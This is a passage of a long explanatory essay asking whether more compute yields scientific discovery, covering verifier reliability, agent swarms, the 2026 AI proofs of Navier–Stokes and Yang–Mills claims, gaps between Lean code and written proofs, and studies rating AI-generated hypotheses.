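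Newer systems try to extend the approach to problems where each test is expensive. In *Large Discovery Models*, by Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), a language model proposes candidates. A statistical model that learns from the results so far then predicts each candidate's score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The software uses its limited tests on candidates that look either promising or informative. On an antibody design task, the average binding energy after 200 tests was 18.2% lower than with a language model alone (lower is better). The researchers had already chosen what to optimise, and they acknowledge that their account does not cover science in which nobody can yet specify the goal or the test.

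### Ten thousand attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is about 10% with 1,000 attempts, 63% with 10,000 and 99% with 50,000. For small *p*, this chance depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, so training that makes each attempt ten times more likely to succeed helps about as much as making ten times as many attempts.

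That calculation assumes someone can recognise the right answer. Suppose the verifier passes every correct candidate but also passes 1% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 candidates, on average about one will be right and about 100 wrong ones will pass. The table shows how this changes with a stricter verifier.

| Bad candidates that pass | Wrong answers that pass, of 10,000 | Chance that a passing answer is right |
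|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 1 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | about 0.01 | 99% |

Running the search for longer does not help, because the ratio of right to wrong answers stays the same. To be useful, a verifier must let bad candidates through much less often than the model produces good ones. Harder problems therefore need stricter verifiers, because good candidates are rarer. A reviewer who catches 99% of bad ideas would be excellent at judging a colleague's work. But if a machine produced 10,000 ideas, nearly all of them bad, the same reviewer would let through about 100 bad ones, which could outnumber the good ones.

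Proof checkers meet this standard. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, lets a computer check every step, and almost no false proof gets through. The main remaining danger is that people translate the theorem into Lean incorrectly, so the computer accepts a valid proof of a different statement.

### When more attempts stop helping

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but copies of one model have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model can find the right idea at all, and that if it can, each attempt succeeds 1 time in 1,000. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is now only about 10%. A million attempts would do no better, because there is a 90% chance that the model can't find the idea however often it tries.

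Technically, a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, but if the chance of producing a particular text is one in 10³⁰, no data centre will ever run enough attempts to find it. Yu and colleagues similarly distinguish testing candidates that a search can already reach from changing which candidates it can reach, and they count only the second as discovery.

More training can sometimes let a model produce ideas it otherwise couldn't. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of inference compute made possible before. This is probably the most important difference between using compute for training and using it for inference, since extra inference only gives a model more tries at what its training has already made possible.

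Experiments with groups of agents suggest that the returns to extra copies fall quickly. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in which most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, but Brown said he had no evidence that it needed so many. He said 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and he gave the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit.

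Ord estimates that the output of a group of agents grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, much as economists find for human teams. A hundred agents would then do the work of 10 to 25. Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that this is too generous for hard problems. He thinks extra agents mostly make the work faster, and that on harder problems the gains from adding them shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, though he would like more data.

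According to Understanding AI, however, a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams of agents beat single agents on certain tests even when the single agents had ample time and resources. Only a team finished one of the tasks. Agents that exchange messages can build on each other's partial results, which independent attempts cannot do. The teams helped most on long tasks where progress could be checked along the way, which is also where FunSearch's scoring helps.

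AI advanced first in mathematics and programming because verifiers supply the rewards that raise *p* during training, and afterwards pick the successes out of many attempts. Tests for code are less strict than proof checkers, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong, but they are easy to repeat. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* observes that developers have worked hard to make reinforcement learning carry over to tasks that are harder to check, so far with little success.

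### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers expect more compute to overcome these limits. They usually cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into chess, Go and speech-recognition programs. This helped at first, but each time simpler programs that used more computation later outperformed them.

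Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, gives a recent example in One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*. Groups of agents learned to organise themselves, though he had expected people would have to design how the agents divide up their work, much as they design a company.

The objection is that results were easy to check in all of Sutton's examples. The rules of chess and Go determine who won, and a speech program's output can be compared with a transcript. Most of science has no such check, because experiments are slow and there is no agreed way to score a question. Inverted Passion's *Why frontier labs are scaling-pilled* defends scaling but accepts that this is the central issue. It argues that scale will beat cleverness if people can easily verify good solutions, and leaves open whether there are valuable fields where they can't.

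Language models are evidence against the objection. Next-token predictions are easy to check against the actual text, and training on them produced abilities that nobody was scoring, such as translation and programming. Training on other easily checked tasks might improve scientific judgement in the same way, but the disappointing results that Pathways AI reports suggest that this transfer is weaker when the tasks are mathematics or coding problems.

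Inverted Passion proposes a verifier for theories too. A model could generate candidate theories and earn a reward for those that describe the observations, especially the anomalous ones, most briefly. General relativity would score well because it explains an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. The idea is reasonable, but the essay doesn't test it with an experiment, and someone would first have to decide which observations a theory should explain before it could be scored.

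## What do the mathematical results of 2026 show?

Results in mathematics can be checked more strictly than those in any other science, so if more compute leads to discoveries anywhere, it should do so there first. This happened in 2026, when AI systems settled several questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades, including one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. People had posed all of these questions, and for the two best-documented results they had also worked out much of the route to an answer.

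### From literature search to disproof

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, and a public website tracks which of them remain open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, replied that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the answers in published papers, and Weil deleted his post. Finding a forgotten paper that answers a question in different vocabulary is useful, but other people had done the mathematics.

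In May 2026, an AI system disproved a conjecture by Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. In a suitably scaled square grid, the number of such pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The disproof shows that for some fixed ε above zero, arrangements of arbitrarily many points exceed this limit.

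A computer search for a single example could not have produced this disproof. One sum was enough to disprove Euler's conjecture about fifth powers, but no single arrangement of points can refute a claim about what happens as *n* grows without limit. The disproof needed a recipe for infinitely many arrangements and an argument that the recipe works. It is therefore much better evidence of mathematical creativity than FunSearch's set of 512 points, although it answered an 80-year-old question rather than posing a new one.

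### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to design aircraft and forecasters use to predict weather, describe how the velocity *u* of a fluid changes:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = ν∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. On the right, ν is the viscosity, which smooths out motion, *p* is the pressure, and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. A second equation, ∇ · *u* = 0, means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense. Nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

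The Clay Institute's Navier–Stokes problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements, A to D. A and B state that flows with no outside force always stay smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats like wallpaper (B). C and D state that a flow can break down in those two settings, and they allow a smooth outside force. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a solution in which the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms, spirals inward, and becomes thinner and faster until its speed is infinite, while total energy stays finite.

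Allowing a force makes the problem easier in one respect, because every incompressible motion *u* then solves the equations for some force. A mathematician can choose any such *u* and any pressure *p*, then define *f* as whatever makes the two sides of the equation balance. But *f* must remain smooth while *u* goes to infinity, so the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity must grow without limit and still cancel almost exactly.

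With no force, they must cancel completely. Some mathematicians care more about the unforced version because it concerns a fluid left to itself, with no carefully designed push to help it break down. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), which sets out one possible attack on the unforced question, lists A and B as still open. The table shows how the September results fit together. The Euler equations are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and the lack of viscosity makes blow-up easier to produce.

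| Equations | Outside force | Blow-up proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | smooth | Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, using language models |
| Euler | none | OpenAI's agents |
| Navier–Stokes | smooth | OpenAI's agents |
| Navier–Stokes | none | nobody yet |

Alpöge is a mathematician employed by Anthropic and Buckmaster is a professor at New York University. They worked together privately, outside their jobs.

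### What the agents did and what people did

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set agents running the new model to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their groups. The researchers assigned some groups to prove smoothness (A and B) and others to prove that it can fail (C and D).

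The researchers also assigned easier problems, including the unforced Euler question. By OpenAI's count, nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, which surprised the company. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

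Solving Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. That is 13 million tokens for each agent, or the length of roughly a hundred books. OpenAI has not published the cost, but its executives told reporters it was "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) gives an estimate of $6 million to $10 million, based on the public price of OpenAI's best available model. The same money would employ one mathematician for 30 to 50 years at a salary of $200,000 a year.

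By this account, people picked the problems, decided how many agents worked on each, and arranged for the groups to share results, but the mathematical content of the later prompts came from the agents' own work. The human decisions still mattered. After the Euler result, a person judged that Navier–Stokes was ready to be solved and moved agents to it. Most of the agents therefore stopped working on the remaining Millennium problems early, so the effort was not a fair test of whether they could solve those problems.

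### Where the ideas came from

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof, if it holds up, by far the most important that an AI model has found. But the proof's strategy was several years old. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had realised that the force term, which others had mostly ignored, might be enough to make the equations break down. Their earlier blow-ups did not qualify for the prize because they used forces that were not smooth enough, or equations easier than the real ones. The remaining task was to keep the blow-up while making the force smooth.

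Buckmaster and Alpöge took up this programme about a year before the announcement and worked on it with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they got blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), a related paper on fluid moving through porous ground, is unusually clear about who did what. Claude picked out the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduced the argument. The human authors supplied the ideas for adapting it to a smoother force. Claude and Codex kept track of the constants, wrote most of the text and formalised the proof in Lean.

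The two sides disagree about how OpenAI came to use a similar approach. Buckmaster told NPR that he believes someone tipped the company off about the method, and he cites circumstantial evidence that it knew more than it admitted. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted the effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem in an entirely different way. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the Navier–Stokes proof, however, used a method similar to the pair's.

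Neither account shows that forcing was the model's own idea. Even if OpenAI's denial is completely true, the agents could have found a similar method in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, and the official statement of the problem mentions forces. The rumour may also have helped, because mathematicians and companies put more effort into a problem when they know it has a solution. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this to computer security, where hearing that a flaw exists is now often enough for someone to set agents to find it.

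Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. In Boden's terms, the proof looks like exploration at a very high level. The unforced Euler result may be better evidence of new ideas, because Alpöge and Buckmaster's approach relied on a force, which this proof could not use. But so far, the claim that its method is really different comes mainly from OpenAI.

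### The checked proof and the written proof

OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a separate formalisation in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they do not contain the same proof. The difference arises from how AI systems turn a written argument into Lean. A person or a program first writes the theorem in Lean. The model then drafts a Lean proof, guided by the written one, and revises it until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only that the final code proves the theorem, so the model can depart from the written argument and will do so if that argument contains a mistake.

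For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1, and asked for that argument in Lean. The statement is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), but the proof used the wrong factors, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model returned a correct proof with the right factors. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

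In the Navier–Stokes work, one lemma concerns an equation whose input is a function *F* and whose solution is *N*⁻¹*F*. It limits how sharply the solution can vary, in terms of how sharply the input varies. Writing ‖*G*‖ₘ for the largest value reached by *G* and its derivatives up to order *m*, the two versions are:

- Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ · ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ · ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

*C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants. The Lean version requires information about one more derivative of the input to reach the same conclusion, so it is a weaker result than the one stated in the paper. Their estimates of the effect of pressure also differ, in both the inequality and the method of proof.

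Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The finding doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, but it means mathematicians have to referee the paper as usual before relying on its lemmas. It also matters for the question of new ideas, because people will look for them in the paper, and Lean has checked only the code.

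Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Because this result covers all possible texts, we can infer little from it about how hard it is to compare one particular paper with its code. In their own tests, GPT-6 Astra pointed out each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes.

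### The 722 manuscripts

By 21 September the new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. At that rate, all 722 would take one user about 90 days of continuous use, although it is unclear whether the average includes failed attempts.

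This figure may matter more for the scaling argument than the 10,000 agents. On Navier–Stokes, an enormous search could have made up for a low chance of success per attempt. A model that settles an open question in three hours must have a fairly high chance of success on that question, and training is what raises that chance. The release gives less information about how hard the questions were. An open problem may have defeated experts for decades, or few people may have tried it.

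Checking has gone more slowly than production. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reviewed the release in November on Xena, a blog run by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who specialises in Lean. OpenAI had retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. About 290 papers did, but in around 38 of those the code doesn't state or prove the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said that it did. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper.

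Even where the code is presented as stating the main theorem, somebody has to check that the statement is correct. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way of writing this in Lean is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of that version would compile, so the error would come to light, but Lean would not expose an error that made the statement easier to prove.

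Reading the formal statement of a theorem can be a large job. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills many volumes. To understand the theorem as stated in the code, a person has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who has carefully checked them all. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and he needed a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it. Both projects formalised theorems that people had already proved, so they are evidence of skill at formalisation, not of new mathematics.

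Buzzard has no particular reason to think that the 722 papers will fail these checks. But nobody had yet carried them out systematically, so the total is best read as a count of claims, most of them probably true, rather than of established theorems.

### Kakeya and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI announced three larger results, one each in mathematics, computer science and physics.

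The Kakeya conjecture grew out of an old puzzle about the smallest area in which a thin needle can turn to face every direction. There is no smallest area, but the conjecture says that a set in *n*-dimensional space that contains a unit segment in every direction must still have dimension *n*. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a statement about how waves spread out over time, in every dimension. Mathematicians had long known that this would also prove the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, a related problem about waves. They had therefore already identified which conjecture to attack to get all three, and the model's contribution was to prove it.

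The claim in computer science is more surprising because it goes against what most experts believed. A standard hard problem called 3-SAT is to decide whether any setting of *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying all settings takes about 2ⁿ steps, and cleverer methods reduce this to 2^(*cn*) for some *c* below 1. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that *c* can't be made arbitrarily close to 0. Researchers have used it to show that many other problems have no fast algorithm. A disproof would remove the basis for those results, but it wouldn't necessarily make any of the problems easy in practice.

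Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI released the model's output for both results so that specialists could start interpreting it. Nobody had proved the hypothesis, so a disproof would contradict no theorem. But the hypothesis is so widely used that the claimed disproof deserves more checking than most before anyone relies on it.

### Half of the Yang–Mills problem

Yang–Mills theory generalises the theory of electromagnetism, and physicists use it to describe the strong and weak nuclear forces. Its predictions match experiments extremely well, but the calculations rely on approximations that mathematicians had never fully justified. The Millennium problem has two parts (Douglas, 2004, *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem*). The first is to prove that the quantum theory exists in four-dimensional space-time. The second is to prove that it has a mass gap, meaning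 that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part.

Its model produced a written proof on 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Formalising it in Lean took until 16 October. The company then gave the material to a committee of five physicists, who declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. The Lean code is about a million lines long and the written proof is 1,147 pages, which the committee said it did not claim to understand fully, according to Mint.

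The committee mostly checked whether the formal theorem was the right one. Proving that some quantum field theory exists would not be enough, because a complicated construction might turn out to describe particles that never interact, and mathematicians have long known how to build such theories. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the first version of OpenAI's theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof does not properly credit the earlier work it builds on.

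Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University did much of that work, developing the main techniques in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious fatal obstacles but was very complicated. "If there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s", he said. On this view, too few people were able and willing to carry out a very long argument, and compute can make up for that shortage. Witten called the proof a very important milestone, but thought it would not change how physicists work. He knows of no comparable foundation for a proof of the mass gap and guesses that one is far off.

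Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, denies that OpenAI has solved even the first part. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he points out that the official description rules out proofs of "weak existence" by compactness, unless they also establish properties of the resulting theory. A compactness argument shows that some of the approximations converge to a theory, but not that they all converge to the same one. Similarly, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … doesn't converge, but you can pick out terms that converge to 0 or terms that converge to 1. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that OpenAI's paper doesn't prove that the limit is unique when space becomes infinitely large.

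Both sides agree that the mass gap remains open and that the code compiles. They disagree about how much must be known about the limit for it to count as a solution. The committee's judgement carries some weight because Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description with Witten, is a member. But the committee's tests were designed to show that the theory is Yang–Mills, and passing them does not guarantee that it satisfies the rule against weak existence.

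OpenAI also claimed to have constructed quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks, and a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' account of the known particles. On 25 November the committee released that material without endorsing it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit argues that the unified theory has nothing to do with the real Standard Model because it lacks a Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass. These claims currently have very little support.

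*Secret Unified Physics Slop*, also by Woit, describes an effort by Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, parallel to OpenAI's, to solve Yang–Mills with AI. They had posted about a thousand pages on a three-dimensional version and said they had an existence proof in four dimensions, in tens of thousands of unchecked pages. If that proof is right, two groups reached the same result within months of each other after decades in which nobody did. That would suggest that the models had become strong enough to finish what Balaban began, and would make it less likely that the result came from a single brilliant insight by one of them.

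### Are there new ideas in the proofs?

Mathematicians who have tried to read the Navier–Stokes paper say they have learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper does not explain which parts are important and which are routine, and that it might help the field after serious rewriting. Terence Tao calls the missing work "proof digestion", which means turning a correct proof into something people understand and can use elsewhere.

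A badly written paper can still contain important ideas. Buckmaster calls OpenAI's paper terribly written, but he says his own was also rushed out, and his contains ideas that he and others consider important. When almost nobody has digested a proof, the failure to find a new concept in it is weak evidence that it has none. Work on digesting the result has also started. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), which appeared in November, is the second half of a treatment of the same kind of blow-up. Part I constructs a flow that keeps its shape as it shrinks, and Part II corrects the remaining error with rapidly oscillating pulses. A reader learns more about how such a proof can work from this division than from the fact that the code compiled.

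The stronger reason for doubt is that, for both Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills, people had already found the approach, tested it on easier cases and identified what remained to be done. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told Head Topics that the Yang–Mills proof shows that language models can carry out long and difficult arguments when the target is fixed and the criteria are written down. He said that choosing the right physical principles is a different kind of task.

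However, human mathematicians get full credit for work of this kind. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by proving part of a conjecture that others had made decades earlier. Ken Ribet had already shown that this would be enough. Wiles is still considered creative, even though others had worked out the approach. He needed new methods to complete the proof, and a proof that fills a gap which stopped every expert usually needs some too. By that standard, the best results of 2026 are well above the level of a working scientist at solving posed problems, even if every famous idea behind them turns out to have come from humans.

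The mass gap and unforced Navier–Stokes problems would be more informative tests. Both can be stated precisely enough for Lean to check a proof, which suits the way these systems work. But Witten sees no existing programme for the mass gap that a model could complete, so a proof of it would be hard to explain as carrying out someone else's plan. If systems with far more compute keep finishing established programmes but make no progress on the mass gap, that would suggest people still supply something the models lack.

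## Do stronger models have better ideas, and can they tell which are worth pursuing?

No proof checker can show that an idea was worth having, so researchers measure the quality of AI-generated ideas by asking people or other models to rate them. These studies show that models that reason at length produce more ideas, and more varied ones, than models that answer immediately. The evidence that those ideas are better is much weaker. Leading models are also bad at predicting which ideas experts will value, but a small model trained on scientists' ratings does considerably better.

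### What scientists thought of the ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. They started with 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted before or without peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A model extracted each paper's puzzle, background facts and hypotheses, and software removed any background text too similar to the hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed their own hypotheses using only the puzzle and the remaining background.

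Each author received five of these with clearly different meanings and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt. The 6,749 scientists who took part returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Average ratings were in the middle of the scale in every field, and were lowest in the social sciences for novelty, feasibility and probability. But the authors did not also rate hypotheses from human colleagues, so we can't use the scores to judge whether a model's ideas are better or worse than a competent scientist's.

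Each one-point rise in an idea's rated probability of being true went with a 0.31-point rise in the author's willingness to adopt it, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Authors rated ideas similar to their own as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and they were more willing to adopt them even after Bao and colleagues controlled for those ratings. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to adopt the models' ideas, although they rated the ideas' quality no lower. An AI could therefore score well with these authors by proposing safe extensions of their most recent papers.

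One clear gap was that the models rarely proposed null hypotheses, which are claims that there is no effect, for example that a popular supplement does not improve sleep. Scientists propose them infrequently, and all 26 models, including two research systems that could search the web, did so even less often. Bao and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that no model proposes null hypotheses spontaneously. They think the cause is that scientists rarely publish null results, so models see few of them in training.

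Adding "not" to a hypothesis takes no imagination, and a user could ask a model for null hypotheses. The difficult part is knowing what a field expects, because the absence of an effect is interesting only to people who expected one. The number of null hypotheses that models offer unprompted doesn't measure whether they know what a field expects.

Bao and colleagues also looked for null claims in the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences. The share of papers without any was falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and rose sharply afterwards. The timing suggests that AI use is making scientists report fewer null results, but many other things changed in science in those years.

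### More reasoning, more ideas

To compare ideas, researchers use software that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are, and texts with the same meaning score near 1. By this measure, Bao and colleagues found that models without extended reasoning gave much the same hypotheses as one another. Reasoning models differed from each other, from the simpler models and from the human authors. Their ideas covered a wider range of meanings than those of the simpler models, and this did not depend only on how many weights a model had. Bao and colleagues could not say whether reasoning models cover a wider range than people do.

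Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, measured the quantity of ideas. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States wrote 155 open-ended questions, such as how one might detect a new fundamental force. A model answers a question, sees its earlier answers and has to produce another. For each new answer, the software calculates

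novelty = 1 − (similarity to the closest earlier answer)

A second model also checks whether each answer makes sense and differs from the earlier ones. The test stops when an answer's novelty drops below 0.15 or the second model rates its coherence below 15 out of 100. The score is the number of answers up to that point.

Extra reasoning greatly increased the number of ideas. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave about 19 ideas per question without extended reasoning and between 32 and 36 with it. OpenAI's o3 gave about 25, while its GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, gave about 11. The gains then levelled off. Setting o3 to low, medium or high effort made little difference. Claude did best with a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens, and slightly worse with a limit of 32,000 or 64,000 because it used fewer tokens at those settings.

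Mathur and colleagues tested 19 base models, or 30 counting versions with different reasoning settings, and compared their scores on scientific questions with their scores on an older test of general questions. The correlation was 0.76, so general scores account for a little under 60% of the variation in scientific scores. Models produced about half as many ideas on the scientific questions as on the general ones. OpenAI's models improved strongly on the general test but seemed to level off on the scientific one, while Anthropic's did better on science than their general scores predicted. Stronger models also varied more from question to question. Their higher averages came largely from producing many ideas on some questions, while on others they soon ran out.

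This is good evidence that more compute produces more ideas, but the coherence threshold of 15 out of 100 is very low, and the test doesn't measure whether an idea is worth pursuing. A scientist who can list 36 ways to detect a new force may not have a better one than a colleague who lists 11.

The ideas are also not always as varied as their number suggests. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*) gave 12 frontier models from four companies the full text of about a hundred papers in materials science and biology, and had each model propose ten new hypotheses per paper. On the materials papers, hypotheses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.72, and those from different companies' models were nearly as similar, at 0.64. On the biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69.

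Bisht and colleagues also calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many really different items a set contains. Ten copies of one idea would score 1, and ten unrelated ideas would score 10. On the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored only 3.6.

Bisht and colleagues attribute this to developers training models towards answers that people prefer, which tend to be familiar ones. The experiment fits this explanation but does not test it, because they compared finished models only with one another. Every hypothesis also had to extend the same paper, which guarantees some similarity. To know whether 3.6 is low, we would need the score of ten scientists who read the same paper.

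Letting models exchange ideas seems to help more than pooling their separate answers. Mathur and colleagues had several models build on each other's suggestions. The groups scored well above any single member, though still only on the number of ideas.

### Novelty against usefulness

In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto ran the first large human study of AI research ideas. They asked more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to compare ideas from a language model with ideas from experts. The researchers, who did not know which were which, rated the model's ideas as more novel but slightly less feasible, a problem that keeps appearing in later work. In 2025 Si and colleagues studied what happened when people carried out the ideas, and named the result the "ideation-execution gap". Typical faults were unrealistic assumptions,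 missing or weak comparisons with existing methods, plans that cost too much, and vagueness about how to do the work.

Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Creativity*, tried to find out whether larger models would close this gap. They represented knowledge as a network in which points stand for concepts and labelled links stand for relations between them. A small language model memorised the links. It then had to find a path between two distant concepts that used certain labels and avoided others. The score for a path *P* is

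creativity = *U*(*P*) × *N*(*P*)

*N* measures novelty and is larger for longer paths and rarer labels. *U* measures usefulness and is zero if the path breaks any rule. An original path that uses a forbidden label therefore scores zero, just as an original experiment that violates a known law is worthless.

Scores rose predictably with model size and training compute, across models of about 1 million, 10 million and 100 million weights. But at every size, novelty fell as Schapiro and colleagues added rules, and this trade-off was no weaker in larger models. The researchers concluded that the gap between novel and workable ideas may be built into current models, and that this casts doubt on their long-term creative potential.

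The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong, partly because its largest model was about 4,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. More importantly, some trade-off between novelty and usefulness is unavoidable, because each added rule removes some of the permitted paths and may remove the most novel ones. Earlier theoretical work that Schapiro and colleagues cite proves that novelty and usefulness limit each other whenever someone makes new things by combining old ones, so human scientists must face the same limit. Human-level creativity therefore depends on how much novelty a model can achieve at a given level of usefulness, and the larger models did better on the combined score.

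The current version of the work centres on a different test, KOMBINE, and its discussion and conclusion contain nothing about how creativity changes with model size. In KOMBINE, full-scale language models connect pairs of unrelated concepts in several ways. An association links the concepts through a chain of facts. An analogy matches the structure of one to the structure of the other. A blend fuses them into a single new concept, as "cyborg" fuses an organism and a machine. For a blend, the model must also state what the two concepts have in common, for example that both are working systems whose parts can fail and need replacing.

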